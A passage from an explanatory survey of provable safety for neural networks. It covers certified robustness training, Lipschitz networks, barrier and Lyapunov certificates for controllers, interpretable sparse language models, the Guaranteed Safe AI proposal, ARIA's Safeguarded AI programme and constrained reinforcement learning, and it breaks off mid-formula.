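| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |

The adversarially trained network withstands attacks on more pictures than either of the others, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about it. For the IBP network, the verifier settles nearly every case, and the share of pictures that survived the attacks is only 0.11 percentage points higher than the share with a proof. Certified training therefore makes robustness provable, but leaves the network less robust against known attacks than adversarial training does.

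One reason for the difference is the number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within the radius, since the verifier may have to consider two cases for each. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the share of these units was about three times as high after a strong form of adversarial training as after IBP.

The figure of "about 0" comes from only ten pictures per network, none of which the verifier could certify in time. Even if the true rate were 5 per cent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that all ten failed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) provides better evidence, using the first 500 test pictures of each dataset and a time limit of 600 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2 per cent of pictures for an adversarially trained network and 64.4 per cent for one with certified training. At 8/255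 the figures were 0 and 35.8 per cent. The gap was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. There, at 1/255, the figures were 17.4 and 32.6 per cent, so adversarial training does not always make a network impossible to certify.

Certified training makes a network easy to verify with the bounds used in training, but other bounds may still fail on it. *SoK* reports tests on seven network designs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each trained once adversarially and once with CROWN-IBP. Plain interval bounds certified 25 to 38 per cent of pictures for the CROWN-IBP networks and none for the adversarially trained ones. CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds than intervals, certified up to 15 per cent for the adversarially trained networks, but for two of the seven designs it certified nothing after either kind of training.

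### The price in accuracy

On easy problems, training for provability barely reduces accuracy. In CTBENCH, ordinary training classified 99.50 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. MTL-IBP classified 99.18 per cent correctly, and 98.37 per cent were provably correct within a radius of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25/255). The digits are white on black, so they stay legible even after large changes in brightness.

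The loss of clean accuracy is much larger for photographs, and it depends on how a developer sets the training program's many options, such as α. Some settings favour clean accuracy and others certified accuracy. Earlier papers typically reported one setting per method, which made it hard to tell whether a new method was better or had only traded one kind of accuracy for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's best settings, where neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls.

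They ran an automatic search three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 training runs each time. Verifying every network thoroughly would have taken too long, so the search used quick, incomplete bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked the best candidates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. All the networks in the table are CNN7s. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for whichever of the two settings listed by Kaulen and colleagues has the higher certified accuracy. The first row is from CTBENCH.

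| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (clean accuracy only) | 91.3 | 91.3 | 48.0 |
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At 2/255, the best methods lose about 11 points of clean accuracy and certify almost two thirds of the images. CROWN-IBP also clearly beats IBP there, so looser bounds do not always train better when both methods are well tuned.

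Clean accuracy falls much further at 8/255. Across all the settings listed, it is between 51 and 56 per cent, and certified accuracy is between 34 and 35 per cent. A network that got 9 in 100 pictures wrong now gets about 45 wrong, even when nobody attacks it. Withstanding changes of 8/255 isn't an extreme demand, because they are still hard to see in most photographs.

Progress at this radius has stalled. An IBP network from 2021 reached a certified accuracy of 34.97 per cent, and none of the newer methods in the table beats it by more than half a percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues found that all four methods, including plain IBP from 2018, contribute to the best trade-offs at 8/255. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39 per cent. This suggests that ordinary ReLU networks, or interval training, limit progress more than the choice of loss does.

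The methods also tend to fail on the same pictures. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on 10,000 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1. There were 93 digits that none of the six could certify. If the methods' failures had been independent, there would have been almost none. Combining several such networks would therefore help less than their individual scores suggest.

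Published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set, and some settings win partly by luck. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that others could compare results, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training pictures held back for tuning. The trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. Having fewer training pictures may explain some of the drop, but the figures in the table are best read as upper estimates of what a developer would get on new pictures.

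### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than provable ones, and two recent methods try to transfer some of that accuracy to provable networks. Both use knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, and the student is a network of the same design that also trains on interval bounds.

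De Palma's method, CC-Dist, penalises differences between the student and teacher networks just before their final layer. It builds on CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, training with the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.9 per cent and certified accuracy from 26.5 to 27.6 per cent. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, and the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

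AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares the final outputs of the teacher and student networks. It replaces the adversarial half of MTL-IBP's loss with a term that is smallest when the student assigns the same class probabilities to an attacked picture as the teacher does to the clean one. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin for the correct class, whereas a teacher that gives one class 90 per cent and another 10 per cent sets a finite target, a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. This may make the loss easier to optimise.

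AD-CERT certified 65.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255, 35.8 per cent at 8/255 and 28.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The paper presents these as the best results for ReLU networks, but it takes most of its comparison figures from CTBENCH. After the more thorough search by Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP certified 30.7 per cent on Tiny ImageNet without a teacher, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP shrinks to about half a percentage point.

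Tuning also complicates the comparison between the two teacher methods. The AD-CERT paper reports that CC-Dist, run with AD-CERT's settings, certified 59.8 per cent at 2/255, almost five points less than De Palma reports. Teachers seem to help, since De Palma's repeated runs show a consistent gain, but careful tuning can achieve a gain at least as large.

### How large a model it works on

The largest dataset on which certified training has worked for ordinary ReLU networks is a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma trained a CNN7 on it with CC-Dist. At a radius of 1/255, average clean accuracy was 28.6 per cent and average certified accuracy was 14.1 per cent. Both are far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing, but the network's adversarially trained teacher reached a clean accuracy of 40.3 per cent. *SoK* found in 2022 that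 only randomized smoothing could certify a meaningful share of full-size ImageNet pictures.

Depth is a particular obstacle. At the start of training, tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers but only with the square root of their width. When Mao and colleagues used IBP to train CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training pictures that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Widening a CNN7 kept helping up to 16 times its usual width, but with diminishing returns, and doubling the width added less than one percentage point of certified accuracy in most tests. The widest version is probably the largest network anyone has trained in this way, and it still has only seven layers.

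### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even do harm. Besides their objection, covered in the previous section, that a certificate can support a wrong answer, they worry about how people will understand the word "guarantee". An organisation that believes its model is safe from attack may neglect other precautions, although the certificate covers only small changes of one kind and an attacker needs only one gap. They call this "security theater". They also doubt that results on standard test sets such as CIFAR-10 carry over to the data that organisations handle.

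They consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that researchers write for specialists who understand the limits. They accept that partial protection has some value, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh it, especially once people without technical training rely on the certificates.

A better reply is that certified accuracy guarantees a rate, which is useful even when nobody knows which individual answers are right. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 64 per cent at 2/255. If an attacker starts with pictures like those in the test set and changes no value by more than 2/255, the network will still classify about 64 per cent of them correctly, whatever the attack, even though some of the altered pictures would receive a certificate for the wrong class. This answers the objection about wrong answers, but not the ones about other kinds of change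 and unfamiliar data. CTBENCH is slightly reassuring about other kinds of change. On digits with 15 kinds of corruption absent from the training data, certified training often improved accuracy over ordinary training, though it failed when the brightness changed.

Whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy on clean pictures depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a model with ordinary training correctly classifies 91 per cent of clean pictures and, at worst, none of the attacked ones. A model trained with MTL-IBP correctly classifies 79 per cent of clean pictures and at least 64 per cent of attacked ones. On these worst-case figures, the MTL-IBP model makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than about 16 per cent of the pictures. Few systems face that many attacks, but in some of them a single error may matter far more than the average error rate.

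Adversarial training is the stronger competitor, with better accuracy than MTL-IBP both on clean pictures (89 per cent) and under known attacks (72 per cent). Certified training is the better choice only if somebody is likely to find an attack that pushes adversarial training's accuracy under attack below 64 per cent, or lower still if most pictures are clean. Stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences, but networks trained with PGD have so far held up well.

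## Can a system be designed so that its safety is easier to prove?

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by changing the loss. Designers can also change the network's structure, or build a whole system around a proof. These approaches work well where the safety property is easy to state, as with image classifiers and many control systems. For language models, they have so far produced small models that are easier to inspect, but no proof that a useful model is safe.

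### Fewer units that can switch

ReLUs that can switch are the main thing that slows an exact verifier down. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore trained networks to have fewer of them. For each ReLU, they added a penalty to the loss:

−tanh(1 + l × u)

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the unit's input. A unit whose input ranges from −1 to 2 can switch between on and off, and its penalty is 0.76. A unit whose input ranges from 1 to 2 is always on, and its penalty is close to −1. Training lowers the loss, so it favours units that stay on or stay off.

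They also made the weights sparse. An extra penalty pushed most weights towards zero, and the program then deleted the smallest ones, which left the verifier with fewer variables. The table shows results for a handwritten-digit classifier at a radius of 0.1. Each row adds one technique to those above it.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Proved robust (%) | Average time per picture (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
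| Adversarial | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22.0 |
| + deleting tiny weights | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.7 |
| + replacing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| + penalty on ReLUs that can switch | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.5 |

The first row is the least certain because the verifier was so slow that the researchers tested only 100 pictures, with a limit of one hour each, compared with two minutes in the other rows. The switching penalty alone made verification 13 times as fast here, and 4 to 13 times as fast across three radii, while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made it 65 times as fast and lowered accuracy by one point.

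The speed-up was smaller on the photographs in CIFAR-10, at 1.6 to 3.7 times. At a radius of 8/255, the penalty raised the share of pictures proved robust from 7 to 20 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent. Certified training can now produce models that are provably robust on about 35 per cent of pictures at that radius, with clean accuracy of at least 50 per cent.

Larger networks could also be harder to verify. At a radius of 0.3 on pictures of digits, a bigger network withstood slightly more attacks than the small one, but the verifier ran out of time more often and proved only 60 per cent of pictures robust, compared with 81 per cent for the small network. Researchers still use the idea for small networks. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalises each unit's distance from the point at which it could no longer switch. Reducing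 that distance can tighten the two lines a verifier uses to enclose the ReLU, even if the unit can still switch.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another design avoids the search altogether. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. If a developer knows L for a classifier, the scores on a single picture are enough to compute a certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the formula for Euclidean distance:

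r = (score of the predicted class − highest other score) / (L√2)

The √2 arises because two scores can move toward each other. If the input moves by r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. The gap between two scores shrinks most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which reduces it by at most √2 × L × r. Within the certified radius, the gap can't reach zero.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections computes the margin directly, so the radius is the margin divided by L, without the √2. Its first layer, which computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, lengthens every change by a factor of √2. A ReLU never lengthens a change. The last layer, which subtracts one unit from the other, can lengthen a change by another factor of √2, so L is at most 2. The margin at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.40, which gives a radius of 0.2, exactly the distance to the nearest input that the network gets wrong.

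Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so developers use the product of the layers' constants as an upper bound. In an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too high, because the change that one layer lengthens most is seldom the change that the next layer lengthens most. The small network doesn't have this problem because its first layer lengthens all changes equally.

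Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any length. Each such layer has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network if the other parts also have a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but doesn't guarantee it.
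- A formula turns any set of trainable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. One example is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is an unrestricted matrix and θᵀ its transpose. This guarantees the constant but adds computation at every training step.
- The training program moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A network with a low Lipschitz constant L still gets small certified radii if its margins are small, so the loss also rewards a margin of at least L√2 × ε for the correct class.

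In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third method to train by far the largest networks in this family, with up to two billion parameters. On full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest network reached a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0 per cent clean accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy. Ordinary networks classify 80 to 90 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the certifiable networks are still much less accurate.

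The smaller radius is also modest. It lets an attacker change one pixel value by up to 36 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or every value in a 224-by-224 picture by less than a tenth of a step. Network size didn't help much with certified accuracy either. An earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with extra computer-generated pictures, had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.7 per cent, although its clean accuracy was almost five points lower.

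The results on CIFAR-10 are more impressive. With generated pictures added to the training data, a network of 512 million parameters classified 92.7 per cent of clean pictures correctly and certified 55.8 per cent at a radius of 0.42, which almost covers a change of 2/255 to every value in the picture. The best certified training in the previous section proved about 65 per cent at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was about 80 per cent. The Lipschitz network was trained on more data and had far more parameters, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. It does show that a network can have a deterministic guarantee on small pictures without losing much accuracy.

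Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs and a verifier may need several minutes. But the certificate is only as sound as the program that computes L. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier, which reported a network as robust on 98.42 per cent of a test set although attacks within the stated radius succeeded more often than that figure allows. A common weakness is using an algorithm that approaches a layer's constant from below, because stopping it early makes L too low and the radius too large.

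Transformers don't fit this design because the effect of a small change in an attention layer grows with the size of the input, so no finite L covers all inputs. Hu and colleagues replaced attention with a step that shifts part of the data to neighbouring positions in the picture. Researchers have also built variants of attention with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, one group has certified classifiers against a limited number of edits, such as inserted or deleted symbols, which would cover a typo but not a paraphrase.

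### Training on counterexamples

When a verifier finds a counterexample, it has also found something to train on. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses this in a loop. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, applied it to a household robot. A small network scores each possible action from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, and has learned these scores from human judgments. One required property was that mopping the floor must get the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The loop works as follows:

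1. Train the network on the data.
2. Ask a verifier for any input within the specification that violates the property. If none exists, stop, because the network is certified.
3. Otherwise, keep the input and find the smallest change to the network's scores that would satisfy the property.
4. Add the input, with the corrected scores and some similar examples, to the training data. Return to step 1.

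Choosing the smallest correction in step 3 keeps the new examples close to the human judgments, so that the network doesn't lose accuracy elsewhere. When the loop ends, it gives a deterministic guarantee. The researchers certified networks with up to ten hidden layers of ten units. The quickest run took two rounds and 43 seconds, and the longest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours.

Those networks have at most 100 hidden units, a third as many as one of the aircraft networks that verifiers routinely handle. The loop is slower than a single verification because each round includes training, a proof attempt and a repair. Fixing one counterexample can also create another, so the loop is not guaranteed to end. Zavatteri and colleagues regard the number of rounds as the main obstacle, and suggest adding the property to the loss so that the first network comes close to satisfying it.

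### Certificates for controllers

The robot's property concerns one decision at a time, but a controller for a vehicle or a power grid makes many decisions in sequence, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. There are too many possible sequences to check them all, but a suitable function can reduce the problem to checking a single step.

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates safe states from unsafe ones. In its simplest form, it needs three numbers, γ ≤ δ < η, and must meet three conditions:

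- B is at most γ in every permitted starting state.
- B is at least η in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

Suppose a tank loses a tenth of its water every minute, and then up to 1 litre flows in. It starts with at most 5 litres and overflows at 12. Let B be the amount of water, with γ = 5, δ = 10 and η = 12. If the tank holds at most 10 litres now, it will hold at most 9 + 1 = 10 a minute later. Since it starts below 10 litres, by induction it never overflows. This one-line proof covers an unlimited number of minutes.

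For a complex system, nobody can guess B, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the verifier into the loss by computing bounds on B over whole regions of states. When the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and no separate proof is needed. This works because the regions can cover all the states that matter, whereas the loss in certified training covers only the training pictures.

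The largest systems in this line of work are much bigger than the counterexample loop can handle. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a traffic network described by 1,000 numbers and a network of oscillators described by 13,659. Competing methods ran out of memory or found no certificate.

They achieved this by considering only monotone systems, in which a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state later. The tank is monotone, so it's enough to check the worst case, with 10 litres in the tank and 1 litre flowing in. Similarly, Alavi and colleagues divide the possible states into cells and check only the cells' boundaries. Under certain conditions, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas it grows exponentially for methods that sample the whole space. The method also requires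 that any state higher than an unsafe one is unsafe too, as with overflowing.

Many systems are not monotone. For example, more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey population. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system may include behaviour that the original cannot produce, so a safe system can fail the test. Their method also assumes monotonicity based on the system's physics or structure and learns everything else from a simulator, so errors in the simulator carry over to the certificate.

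A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters an unsafe state, while a Lyapunov function shows that it reaches a target state, such as a pole balanced upright. The Lyapunov function V is like height above the bottom of a bowl. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. The set of starting states from which the system reaches the target is called the target's region of attraction.

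Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. The region of attraction, meaning the states from which the controller brings the system to its target, can be a tiny part of the possible states. For a cart balancing a pole, a four-variable system, it filled less than 1 per cent of the training area, so almost all random samples would fall outside it. In the first stage, the program searches for training points both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training area when it finds paths that reach the target from further away. In the second stage, it looks for counterexamples and trains on them. Training on counterexamples alone didn't work, because with a poor initial controller they accumulated faster than training could remove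 them.

Li and colleagues then verify the conditions with α,β-CROWN, which they extended to handle derivatives. The proved or estimated regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and verification was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as with an older solver. The proof leaves out a small area around the target, where the trained V is never exactly right, so it shows that the system gets close to the target, which is usually enough in practice.

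A network's structure can also remove part of this work. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose form ensures that V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The method has not yet been extended to systems with more variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller with a different certificate, which shows that paths from different starting points converge.

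Designing a system so that its safety is easier to prove works best for controllers. Unlike with a chatbot, engineers can often write down how the system behaves and can easily define the unsafe states.

### Language models that people can inspect

Since nobody can state precisely what a safe language model is, some researchers try to make the model's workings understandable instead. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. It is hard to trace how an ordinary transformer reaches an answer because each unit connects to thousands of others, whereas each unit in a sparse model has only a few connections.

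To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers deleted every part that the task didn't need. One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in words. Two units in the first layer detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. A later attention step copies this information from the opening mark to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. On average, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

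Sparsity makes a model both faster to verify and easier for people to understand, because there are fewer connections to consider. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The largest current models are thousands of times bigger. Even a fully understood circuit is only empirical evidence about one task and doesn't bound what the model will do on others.

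Jason Gross and colleagues tried to close that gap in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by turning an explanation of a model into a proof about it. Their models were transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs. A computer can try them all, which proves the model's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Trying every possible input to a real language model would take longer than the age of the universe.

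A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of a few relevant numbers, and bounds the effect of everything else. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. However, the guarantee is weaker, showing an accuracy of at least about 95 per cent for models whose true accuracy is close to 100 per cent. Shortening the proof further weakened the bound further.

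Across 151 trained models, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. This makes proof length a useful test of whether somebody understands a model. The main obstacle they found to extending such proofs to larger models is that trained weights contain small, patternless irregularities. A proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and these allowances add up from layer to layer. The task, picking the largest of four numbers, was also unusual in having a perfect specification, since everyone agrees on the right answer.

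### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying the controller approach to AI in general. Their Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a sound limit on the probability that it does.

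In the water tank example, the world model is the rule that a tenth of the water drains away and at most 1 litre flows in. The specification is that the tank never holds 12 litres, and the verifier checks the three conditions on B. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would have to include generators, weather and demand, and the specification might limit the yearly probability of a blackout.

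The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. A proof that a 10-litre tank won't overflow may assume that no more than 1 litre can flow in. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres flow in, the tank overflows within a minute, even though the proof is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit this problem by requiring the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact. The world model can combine several competing models, and can include some possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The specification should reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

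### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible outside narrow engineering problems. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. To predict whether an answer about chemistry will harm somebody, a world model would have to include the reader's intentions, skills and access to equipment.

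One response is to learn the model from data, but this has its own problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone don't make a learned model safe to rely on. Small errors accumulate over long predictions. A program that plans with the model also searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to find those whose results the model overestimates. In one of their examples, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and takes it. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may still be wrong in exactly the cases the planner selects.

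A cautious world model is a better answer to this, because the proof covers every outcome the model allows, including unlikely ones. But caution also limits what the system can do. If the tank's model allowed for burst pipes, the present tank could not be certified, and the owner would need a larger drain. For a grid or a hospital, a model that allowed for everything conceivable would rule out almost every useful action.

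A system can also compare the world model with reality while it runs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a monitor that checks whether new observations fit the model, and a backup controller that can take over from the main one. This helps when trouble develops slowly. A flow meter would detect the burst pipe, but if the tank already held 10 litres, the warning would come less than a minute before the overflow.

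Specifying harm is at least as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "causing" is easy to define formally, though philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions for a particular context. Ammann mentions limiting how much an action may raise the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI system for harm that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to list the bad outcomes.

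Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument for trying is the history of engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent. This is a good reply to the objection that a proof never quite matches reality, since bridge designers' models of wind and steel are imperfect but still prevent most failures. It is a weaker reply to the objection about modelling people, because people, unlike steel, can change their behaviour to get round a safety rule. Bridge designers could also test their theories on many similar bridges. On present evidence, the approach suits a grid controller much better than a general assistant.

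### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the strongest practical objection was that few developers could afford formal verification, which took experts years even for small programs. It could be worth the effort, as in a US military research project in which attackers failed to break into verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which reduces the human effort that proofs require. Finding a proof may still take enormous effort, but a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. A Lyapunov function can likewise be hard to find but checked without trusting the system that found it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover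 every case.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, a proof of safety still needs a world model and a definition of harm, and mistakes in these matter more because almost everything else becomes automatic. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI system could prove that in seconds. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find gaps in them. AI systems can also help write the specifications and assumptions, but people then have to check that the result expresses what they meant.

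AI-written proofs can also be about what a model produces rather than the model itself. If an AI agent writes a program with a proof that the program is secure, the user can rely on the program without knowing anything about the agent's weights. This makes some uses of an unverified model much safer, although it neither builds safety into the model nor certifies it. This approach doesn't help with advice, persuasion or other outputs for which nobody can write a specification.

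### The state of ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest public test of these ideas, has moved in the same direction. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was its first director. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

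In November 2025, ARIA stopped a funding round for specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed, because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and later cancelled a second round for physical applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that developers had made high-risk models openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

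The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. Existing projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for further projects. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

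## What does constrained reinforcement learning guarantee?

Proofs about controllers depend on an accurate description of the system. Engineers who lack one often train the controller in a simulator, using trial and error guided by rewards, but a controller trained only to maximize reward may take dangerous shortcuts. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a separate limit on harm, usually on average harm. Training is meant to keep the controller within that limit, but it doesn't prove that the finished controller will stay there.

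### Reward, cost and a limit

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it. At each step, an agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and returns a reward r and a cost c. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

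maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, d is the limit, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 500 steps counts less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start.

A simpler approach would subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the right multiple is hard to find. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a fast route past people, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 per trip, or a slow route with a reward of 6 and no cost. If the limit is an average cost of 1 per trip, the best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below 1 per unit of cost, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, and with a penalty above 1, by always taking the slow one. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump with a simulated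 four-legged robot, which incurred very high costs at a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn reward at a penalty of 5.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty, λ, during training. It rewrites the problem as

maximum over π of the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

If a policy respects the limit, the minimum is J(π), at λ = 0. If it breaks the limit, a larger λ always makes the result worse, so there is no minimum and the policy can't win. The training program alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

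λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

Here α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

In the warehouse example, λ starts at 0 and α is 0.15. The robot takes the fast route, which exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises by 0.45 per update until it reaches 1.35. The slow route is then better, so the cost drops to zero and λ falls by 0.15 per update. At 0.9 the fast route is better again. From then on, the robot takes the fast route in one round out of four. The cost averaged over many rounds equals the limit, but each individual policy has either four times the permitted cost or zero cost.

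Neural networks change more gradually than this robot, but they can also oscillate. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to stay safe because they oscillated near the limit. The Lagrangian method is designed to satisfy the limit only once training has settled down, which is a problem if the robot learns in a real factory.

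### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, or nearly so. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions. The estimated cost must be within the limit, and the new policy must choose actions much as the old one does. The algorithm measures this difference by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may not exceed δ. They prove that the new policy then satisfies

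J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

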